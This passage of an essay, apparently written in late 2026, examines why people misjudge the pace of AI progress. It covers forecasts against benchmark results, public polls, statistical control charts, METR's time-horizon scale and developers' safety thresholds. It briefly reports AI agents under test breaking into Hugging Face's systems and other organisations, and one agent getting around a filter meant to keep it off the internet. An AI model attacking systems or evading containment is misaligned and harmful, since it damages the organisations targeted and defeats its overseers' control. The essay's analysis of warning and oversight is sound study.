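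The essay's example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% on the first version in late 2024. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in early 2025 and a third in March 2026. Leading models at first scored below 1% on the third. How quickly models solve each version is informative too, because for quite a while designers who keep looking will probably find something that people can do and models can't.

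All three positions could be right. AI could exceed forecasters' expectations and still disappoint the companies that buy it, and high test scores could mean less than people thought they would before any AI system achieved them.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Elsewhere, Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared that September, compared with 6 for other models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 in September 2026. These scores fit a steady climb at the faster rate, with little sign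 of a further jump.

Researchers have also run out of hard tests quickly. In late 2024, the best model solved 2% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so the early and late scores don't come from quite the same test.

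OpenAI also claims 99.9% on the third version of ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed that score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), but only with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. Either score is a large rise in six months.

Progress is less even on other tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The gap was about 45 Elo points, which under the usual formula means a judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a board-game test in July on which models struggled to learn from experience, the same weakness that made Patel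 pessimistic. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) noted that AI still failed more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The MIT researchers found that AI's abilities across thousands of tasks were rising quickly but smoothly, and that sudden surges were the exception.

### Forecasts and what happened

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the first outcomes. The institute has since set up a panel that regularly answers new questions. In a separate survey around the end of 2024, 413 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

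| What people forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI reaching gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 40% | 40.7% |
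| Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% (experts) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The 2022 forecasters also underestimated scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the actual results of these tests and the olympiad, and experts gave 24.6%. Four underestimates suggest a bias, even though they were not independent, since the same improvements in AI drove all four results.

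The LiveCodeBench miss is less dramatic than it looks. The score came from a set of 15 problems, according to a footnote in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Before the jump, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. Todd gives a much higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

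The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. These are seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to validate it. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

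The finding that nearly everyone was too cautious favours Todd's own view, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level general AI by 2030. But he also reports his own misses, and the institute's figures point to the same conclusion. He found that leaders of AI companies, by contrast, expected progress slightly too soon, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

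Some forecasts were accurate, and others predicted faster progress than occurred. The median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, with Cybench the main exception. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that several of the project's staff, who expect rapid progress, predicted higher scores than AI achieved on two tests of programming and research engineering. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analysed an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, less clearly, economic indicators. Todd notes that he and most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

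Forecasters have fairly consistently underestimated AI's test scores, but not its effects on the economy. Revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasters haven't consistently expected general AI, meaning a system that matches people across most tasks, to arrive sooner as scores have risen. Metaculus's expected dates moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when they stood at August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a fuller version. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives later dates, with the median expert expecting general AI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it comes this century. However, it uses a demanding definition, under which the system must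 outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Forecasters who push their dates back while scores beat predictions may have concluded that the scores mean less than they once thought.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also overestimate what AI does for them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Qi and Wang report that the programmers expected AI to make them more than 20% faster. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them time, but AI had slowed them down by 19%.

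METR tried again with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, though the data were consistent with anything from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less. METR thought these figures probably understated the gain, because many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI, which kept those tasks out of the comparison. The programmers' belief in 2025 may therefore have been wrong at the time but about right a year later.

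The trial is good evidence that people can't judge AI well from how it feels to use, even in their own work. It doesn't show that they overestimate AI progress, because the programmers judged a tool at one point in time and weren't asked how fast it would improve.

Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to study how misjudging AI affects a worker who divides limited effort between projects. If he overrates the AI, he checks its work too little, and over some range a more capable system makes the total output worse. If he underrates it, output still improves as the system does, but more slowly.

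### Four reasons to misjudge the pace

Recalibration can make people unimpressed without making their forecasts worse. Test scores are on a fixed scale, so getting used to better models doesn't change what 33% means when people forecast next year's best score. If anything, someone used to rapid progress should predict more of it. The evidence for recalibration therefore comes from impressions, such as Chatbot Arena votes and the quiet reception of the Turing test result. The AI Futures Project also reports that AI became a prominent public concern more slowly in 2025 than forecasters expected, but people may have been worrying about other things.

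The institute's panel offers a better check because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale marked with earlier technologies, such as credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Months of rapid progress did not make AI seem more ordinary to them, but standards are less likely to drift on a scale with these markers than on a question about whether something is impressive.

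Some people also notice when their own view is out of date. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster retracts his judgment from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

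Poor intuition for exponential growth is a more likely explanation for the missed forecasts. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, described as a yearly pollution index, and asked them to estimate the value five years later. The series nearly triples each year, so the answer is about 22,000. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Instructions about exponential growth didn't help, and neither did daily experience with growing quantities.

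Test scores can mislead people in a similar way. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems on a test, and its odds of solving one double every four months. It will solve 7.5% after eight months, 14% after a year and 91% after three years. Someone who drew a straight line through the first eight months would expect 27% after three years. Todd admits to a version of this mistake. He didn't see that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

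But the institute's panel made a different error in 2026. The experts apparently expected exponential growth, but at the older, slower rate. They knew that on 20 April the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours long. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies that this length doubles about every seven months, almost exactly the average pace since 2019 that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites from METR. Todd describes the same problem in early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last and often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends.

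Ordinary users don't see many of the gains because they rarely ask a chatbot to do things like prove a theorem. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 27% of Americans said they had never used AI (Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026)). The public members of the institute's panel expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2037, while the experts say 2030 and the superforecasters 2028. The public's average rating of AI's future importance also barely moved in nine months, from 7.18 to 7.25. Both results fit with the public not having seen the gains. The public may also just have less practice at forecasting, because educated members of the public did far worse than experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI.

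Even specialists can't see everything from outside AI companies. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, a website that summarised the assessment, METR's figure for recent progress was higher than Anthropic's, mainly because METR's included newer, unreleased models. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months. But the assessment was a subjective estimate about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

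People also have good reasons to distrust benchmarks. Margondai and colleagues cite research suggesting that models have memorised parts of a popular programming test and that 6.5% of the questions in a general-knowledge test have errors in their official answers. Companies also grade many of their own models. Someone who is unimpressed by a record score may have thought carefully about what it shows.

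Still, doubts about what a score means don't excuse a poor forecast of the score. If models memorise answers, their scores go up, so a forecaster who expected this should have predicted higher scores. Memorisation also doesn't explain the olympiad result, because the problems were new. Officials certified that Google's system scored 35 points out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard. Of the AI results that forecasters considered in the 2022 tournament, they had thought this one least likely.

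Of the four causes, expecting progress to continue at a slower exponential rate best fits the recent forecasting errors. Reasoned doubt and gains people don't see better explain why many consider AI progress less important than the scores suggest.

### Have repeated alarms dulled the response?

Public concern about AI has risen in American polls that asked the same question at two dates. Company leaders and researchers have been warning about AI for years, and most of the worst outcomes they describe haven't happened. If those warnings worked like false tornado alarms, concern should have faded.

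| Poll | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Gallup and Bentley University | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) |

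Concern about AI rose unevenly. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years. Concern among younger adults kept rising, and 55% of them are now more concerned than excited. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, attitudes in the Gallup poll had improved for two years before they worsened. Anyone who stopped polling in 2025 could have concluded that people were getting used to AI.

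If this is sensitization, the arousal should also spread to other things, and people's worries have spread. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 65% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their community and that nearly two-thirds think AI will worsen education. But a simpler explanation is that people have more to worry about. Among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and someone starting a career can worry about that without being generally alarmed. People have also noticed how fast AI is advancing, since Newsmax reports that 51% told Quinnipiac it was developing faster than they had expected.

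In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Pew's June survey came before all of this, so the break-ins can't have caused the rise it measured. Polls taken afterwards found a great deal of concern:

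- In mid-September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though very few wanted to stop AI altogether (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).
- In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).
- In another October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

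None of these reports includes earlier results for the same question, so the polls can't show how much of the concern the break-ins caused.

OpenAI's response did grow. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). On 20 September, an agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. This breach was much smaller, but OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Other press reports linked the second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, which would make the trigger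 more serious.

A company that has just learned what its agents can do has good reason to lower its threshold for acting, so a stronger reaction to a weaker event may not be sensitization, even if it looks like it. OpenAI was also under outside pressure, since a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack earlier that month.

President Donald Trump, by contrast, called warnings about AI a "hoax" and resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, though he also had technology leaders sign a voluntary agreement to police themselves. His response doesn't suggest that he had become habituated to repeated warnings, because competition with China would be a reason to resist a slowdown even after the first one.

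Pollsters could learn more by asking October's questions again after several months without a serious incident. The concern should fade if it is mostly arousal, but largely remain if people have changed their minds about what AI can do.

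## Fixed reference points and rate-of-change alerts

A machine that cuts bolts wears down a little every day, so the bolts slowly get longer. A worker who compares each bolt with the one before it won't notice the change, but he will if he compares each one with a measurement written on the wall. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control for the American Bell telephone system, turned this idea into a chart, and factories still use charts like his. Anyone watching a slowly growing threat can do much the same by writing down a dated standard and not changing it.

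### Control charts

To make a Shewhart chart, an engineer measures bolts while the machine making them is running well and calculates their mean and standard deviation. She draws limits three standard deviations above and below the mean and doesn't move them afterwards. If the machine stays the same and the measurements follow a bell curve, only about one reading in 740 will land above the upper limit, so a reading above it is a good reason to stop the machine.

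The chart's weakness is that she judges each reading by itself. One bolt that is two standard deviations too long means little, but ten in a row mean a lot. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up how far the readings exceed the target. His cumulative sum, or cusum, also subtracts an allowance k each time, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up:

new sum = old sum + (reading − target) − k, or 0 if the result is negative

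The readings are in standard deviations, and the alarm sounds when the sum passes a limit h. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the shift the engineer wants to catch. For a given frequency of false alarms, no other chart detects a shift of that size faster. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation. The software company SigmaXL defaults to an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, but notes that some statisticians prefer an allowance of about 0.9 to avoid false alarms.

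S. W. Roberts introduced a third kind of chart in 1959, as Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* describes. The engineer averages all the readings so far, giving older ones less weight. The observer in the weather model updated his idea of normal with the same arithmetic, but he compares the latest reading with the moving average, so the average hides the trend. Roberts compared the moving average with a fixed line, so the averaging smooths out noise without hiding the trend. SPC for Excel's *Keeping the Process on Target* recommends drawing that line at the target value.

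### One slow rise and five alarms

Suppose a signal starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 standard deviations per period. If an observer's baseline adapts to the signal (α = 0.2), the gap between the two stops growing at 0.5 standard deviations, so an alarm set to sound at a gap of 3 never does.

A cusum with a target of 0, an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 does better. For the first five periods the signal is no higher than the allowance, so the sum stays at 0. Period 6 adds 0.1, period 7 adds 0.2, and so on. The alarm sounds in period 15, when the sum rises from 4.5 to 5.5. The signal is then 1.5, halfway to Shewhart's upper limit.

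Engineers judge an alarm by its average run length, the average number of readings before it sounds. The software company SAS explains that the run length should be long while the process is on target and short once the process has moved off target.

| Alarm | Sounds at period | Average run length when nothing is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading more than 3 above an adaptive baseline | Never | About 450 |
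| Shewhart: reading more than 3 above a fixed baseline | 31 | About 740 |
| Page: cusum above 5 | 15 | About 930 |
| Roberts: moving average more than 1 above a fixed baseline | 14 | About 1,100 |
| Slope of a line through the last 30 readings, more than 3 standard errors above 0 | 18 | More than 1,000 |

(Roberts's limit is 1 because a moving average with α = 0.2 varies only a third as much as single readings do.)

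The middle column ignores noise, which makes Shewhart's line look slower to raise an alarm than it is. In noisy data an unusually high reading can cross the line early, and half the time one will have done so by period 19. Noise will also set off the adaptive alarm about once in 110 periods while the signal rises. By the time that happens, the signal has typically risen by 11 standard deviations, and people may well take the alarm for another false one.

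### Alerts on the rate of change

An alarm on an adaptive baseline is in effect a rate-of-change alarm. With α = 0.2, a steady rise of 0.6 per period produces a gap of 3, and that is six times the rate in the example. Lowering the limit to 0.45 would catch the slower rise, but noise alone would then set off the alarm in about a third of quiet periods. A rate-of-change alarm works much better if it uses many readings, as the fitted line in the table does.

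For anything that grows by a percentage, the trend line should be fitted to the logarithms of the readings. The camp across the border, growing by 10% a month from 60 tents, gains six tents in the first month and about a hundred in the thirtieth, but on a logarithmic scale the increase is the same every month. The camp doubles about every seven months, yet to an observer with an adaptive baseline it never looks more than one and a half times its normal size. If he instead compares each count with the count from a year earlier and raises the alarm when it has doubled, he will do so in the eighth month, at about 130 tents.

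Rate-of-change alerts also have drawbacks. A camp that goes from one tent to three has tripled, so an analyst who watches many small camps will get many pointless alerts. The alerts also stop when growth stops. If a camp settles at a thousand tents, its count a year later will show no growth, although the enemy could attack at any time. An alert based on the camp's size would still be active, so a careful analyst would use both kinds.

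### Baselines that are wrong or out of date

A cusum depends heavily on its target. If the engineer sets the target half a standard deviation too low, the excess in an average reading exactly cancels the allowance, so nothing pulls the sum back towards zero. The average run length then falls from about 930 periods to about 38. The same happens if she sets the target correctly and the process later changes harmlessly. A fixed baseline that is never revised will eventually produce meaningless alarms, but frequent revision turns it into an adaptive baseline.

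Climate services deal with this by keeping more than one baseline. The World Meteorological Organization defines a "normal" as a 30-year average, which weather services update every ten years, most recently to 1991–2020. Farmers and power companies need recent averages like these to plan for next year's weather. But when 1991–2020 replaced 1981–2010, the global baseline rose by about 0.2 °C, so the same warm temperature looked about 0.2 °C closer to normal.

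Scientists measure climate change against the average temperature for 1850–1900, a baseline they keep fixed. Copernicus, the EU's climate service, put 2024 at 1.60 °C above that average and 0.72 °C above the 1991–2020 average. A weather presenter who says that a month was "above normal" almost always means above a recent average, such as the one for 1991–2020.

Scientists chose the older baseline because thermometers covered enough of the world by then, so it isn't quite pre-industrial. The UN's climate panel estimates that the world had already warmed by about 0.1 °C since 1750, though the uncertainty is larger than the estimate. An error this small matters little for measuring a long rise, but it matters more for governments deciding exactly when the world has passed 1.5 °C.

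### Files and fresh observers

Cynthia Grabo gave warning analysts similar advice, without calculations. *Anticipating Surprise*, a shortened version of a handbook she wrote for American analysts in the early 1970s, tells them to keep files of indicators and a running chronology of anything that might bear on an attack, including reports that look minor at the time. She thought people who write up each day's news lose sight of evidence that has been accumulating for months.

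Grabo's chronology has no allowance, though. Every drill adds an entry and none is ever removed, so after a few years even a harmless neighbour has a thick file. The thickness is informative only if the analyst knows how many entries a quiet year usually produces.

The method has also lost favour. Wirtz, who blamed the "risk paradox" for Israel's surprise in 2023, calls it time-tested but says that policymakers and the public now expect "specific event predictions" of who will act, where, when and why. A list of indicators can show only that an opponent's posture is changing and that danger is growing. Specific predictions are especially hard to make about a slow build-up, which can be visible for years before anyone sets a date. V.'s detailed warnings about Hamas, for example, included no date. Hanauer and Connell say that American analysts also get little or no training in warning.

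Another common remedy is to bring in someone who hasn't watched the build-up. A newcomer needs the file too, and it probably helps to read it before hearing colleagues' opinions, though this is a guess. The teams meant to challenge the Israeli army's assumptions about Hamas ended up largely sharing them.

### A fixed scale for AI, and its ceiling

Chen and colleagues corrected for Chatbot Arena voters' rising standards by subtracting the change in votes on other fixed models. Another solution is a scale that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. The best-known one for AI comes from METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with programmers.

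METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. An AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model's h is two hours, it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, since it is usually several times faster than a person.

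The doubling time of h measures its rate of change directly, but people can still misjudge it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR recounts that on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, and she added some in case the faster recent pace continued. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra then expected more than 100 hours by December.

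A fixed scale and a known rate didn't keep her from making the same error as many other forecasters, but they let her discover it in February instead of December. That is an advantage over having only an impression that AI is "getting better".

By then METR had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Its set contained 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. When a model solves nearly every task, its results are weak evidence of how much harder a task it could manage. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

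In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Extending a scale this way is necessary, but it makes later readings harder to compare with earlier ones.

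An earlier change of tasks shows how much the choice of tasks can affect measured progress. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Measurement error usually affects the rate of change less than the level. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the ratio between any two would be right, and so would the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor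 of 2.3. He couldn't test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the rate.

A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to compare how long each task takes humans with how difficult it is for the models. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

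The sharpest criticism is that the scale measures the wrong thing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's scale gives estimates 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A gap is not surprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR warns that real work is messier. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which is a more serious problem for anyone using the scale to judge how fast AI is improving.

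OpenAI's own figures still show rapid change on real tasks. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success roughly tripled in both groups. Outsiders can't check these estimates, but comparing tasks of the same length at two dates is the right way to measure change.

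### Thresholds under pressure

A fixed reference point also needs people who will act when a reading passes it. The space shuttle's booster rockets were designed so that hot gas would not erode the rubber seals between their segments. NASA's engineers found erosion on the second flight, in 1981, and again on later ones, but each time the shuttle came home safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA was reassured because the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, which it called a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design allowed no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The original standard was still on paper, but in practice NASA judged erosion by what earlier flights had survived.

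AI developers have also set thresholds in their safety frameworks, which name abilities that would make a model much more dangerous and list what the company will do if a model acquires them. Developers wrote the first frameworks in 2023, when models were far from the higher thresholds, and have changed the frameworks as models got closer.

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not keep developing a model whose risk stayed at the top level, "Critical", after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI first treated a model as reaching the next level down, "High", for hacking, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Seven months later it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical.

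This did have consequences. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. But the public got a restricted version within days. OpenAI also announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, though this followed the attack on Hugging Face, which is a better reason to change the rules than finding them inconvenient.

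In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company introduced regular risk reports and published safety plans instead. Anthropic has a point that a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, but that was just as true when it made the promise, so changed circumstances don't fully explain the rewrite.

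One of Anthropic's thresholds is a rate-of-change alert, reached if AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether this was happening, using internal data and staff interviews, and reported on it in the heavily redacted *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Globaia summarised. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

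That result shows that even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. The interval includes 2, so the data don't settle whether the pace had doubled. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the extra speed, its contribution is a factor of about 1.6. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

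The choice of reference period also matters. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Someone who always compared the latest year with the one before would stop seeing a doubling once the faster pace had lasted two years, even if AI was still improving twice as fast as it used to.

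People who looked at much the same evidence reached different conclusions about when Anthropic passed the line:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.
- Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the company did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
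- A day later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its expected future models and overall rate of progress (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes both documents).

Anthropic could have waited until a current model had clearly crossed the line, but it didn't, which counts against the suspicion that companies will always explain a threshold away. Less reassuringly, outsiders thought the line might already have been crossed in July, and the public can't see most of the evidence. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

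### Does any of this improve warning?

The evidence for control charts is good where outcomes can be counted. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients before his arrest in 1998. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later applied a sequential test closely related to Page's cusum to the deaths among his patients, and found that it would have raised the alarm in the mid-1980s. Knowing the answer in advance makes detection look easier than it is. Spiegelhalter writes in *The Art of Statistics* that a pilot of the same kind of monitoring soon flagged a doctor with an even higher death rate than Shipman's. This doctor worked in a town full of retirement homes and helped dying patients stay at home instead of going to hospital. The monitoring had correctly detected a high death rate, but it took a person to find the explanation.

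Military warning has nothing comparable. Attacks are rare, and a successful alert may prevent the attack. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that even sorting past warnings into successes and failures is too simple. The clearest success for a fixed reference is Washington's comparison of the Russian force on Ukraine's border with the force a full invasion would need. But the Americans also had better intelligence than most of their allies, so it is hard to say how much the comparison added. Israel had an excellent reference point in Hamas's own attack plan, but the army never made it the standard for judging each new drill.

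A better alarm also does not guarantee that people will respond. Once a cusum passes its limit, its alarm keeps sounding until somebody resets it, and people may get used to that too. In the app-store experiment, warnings that changed their appearance kept students' attention longer, but nobody knows whether varied briefings would do the same for generals.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could answer part of this. Researchers could give analysts monthly reports on a dozen past build-ups, only some of which ended in attacks. Half of the analysts would see each month's figure beside the previous month's, and the other half would see it beside a figure from before the build-up began. Counting hits and false alarms in each group would show whether the fixed figure helps analysts distinguish the two kinds of build-up or only makes them more likely to raise an alarm.
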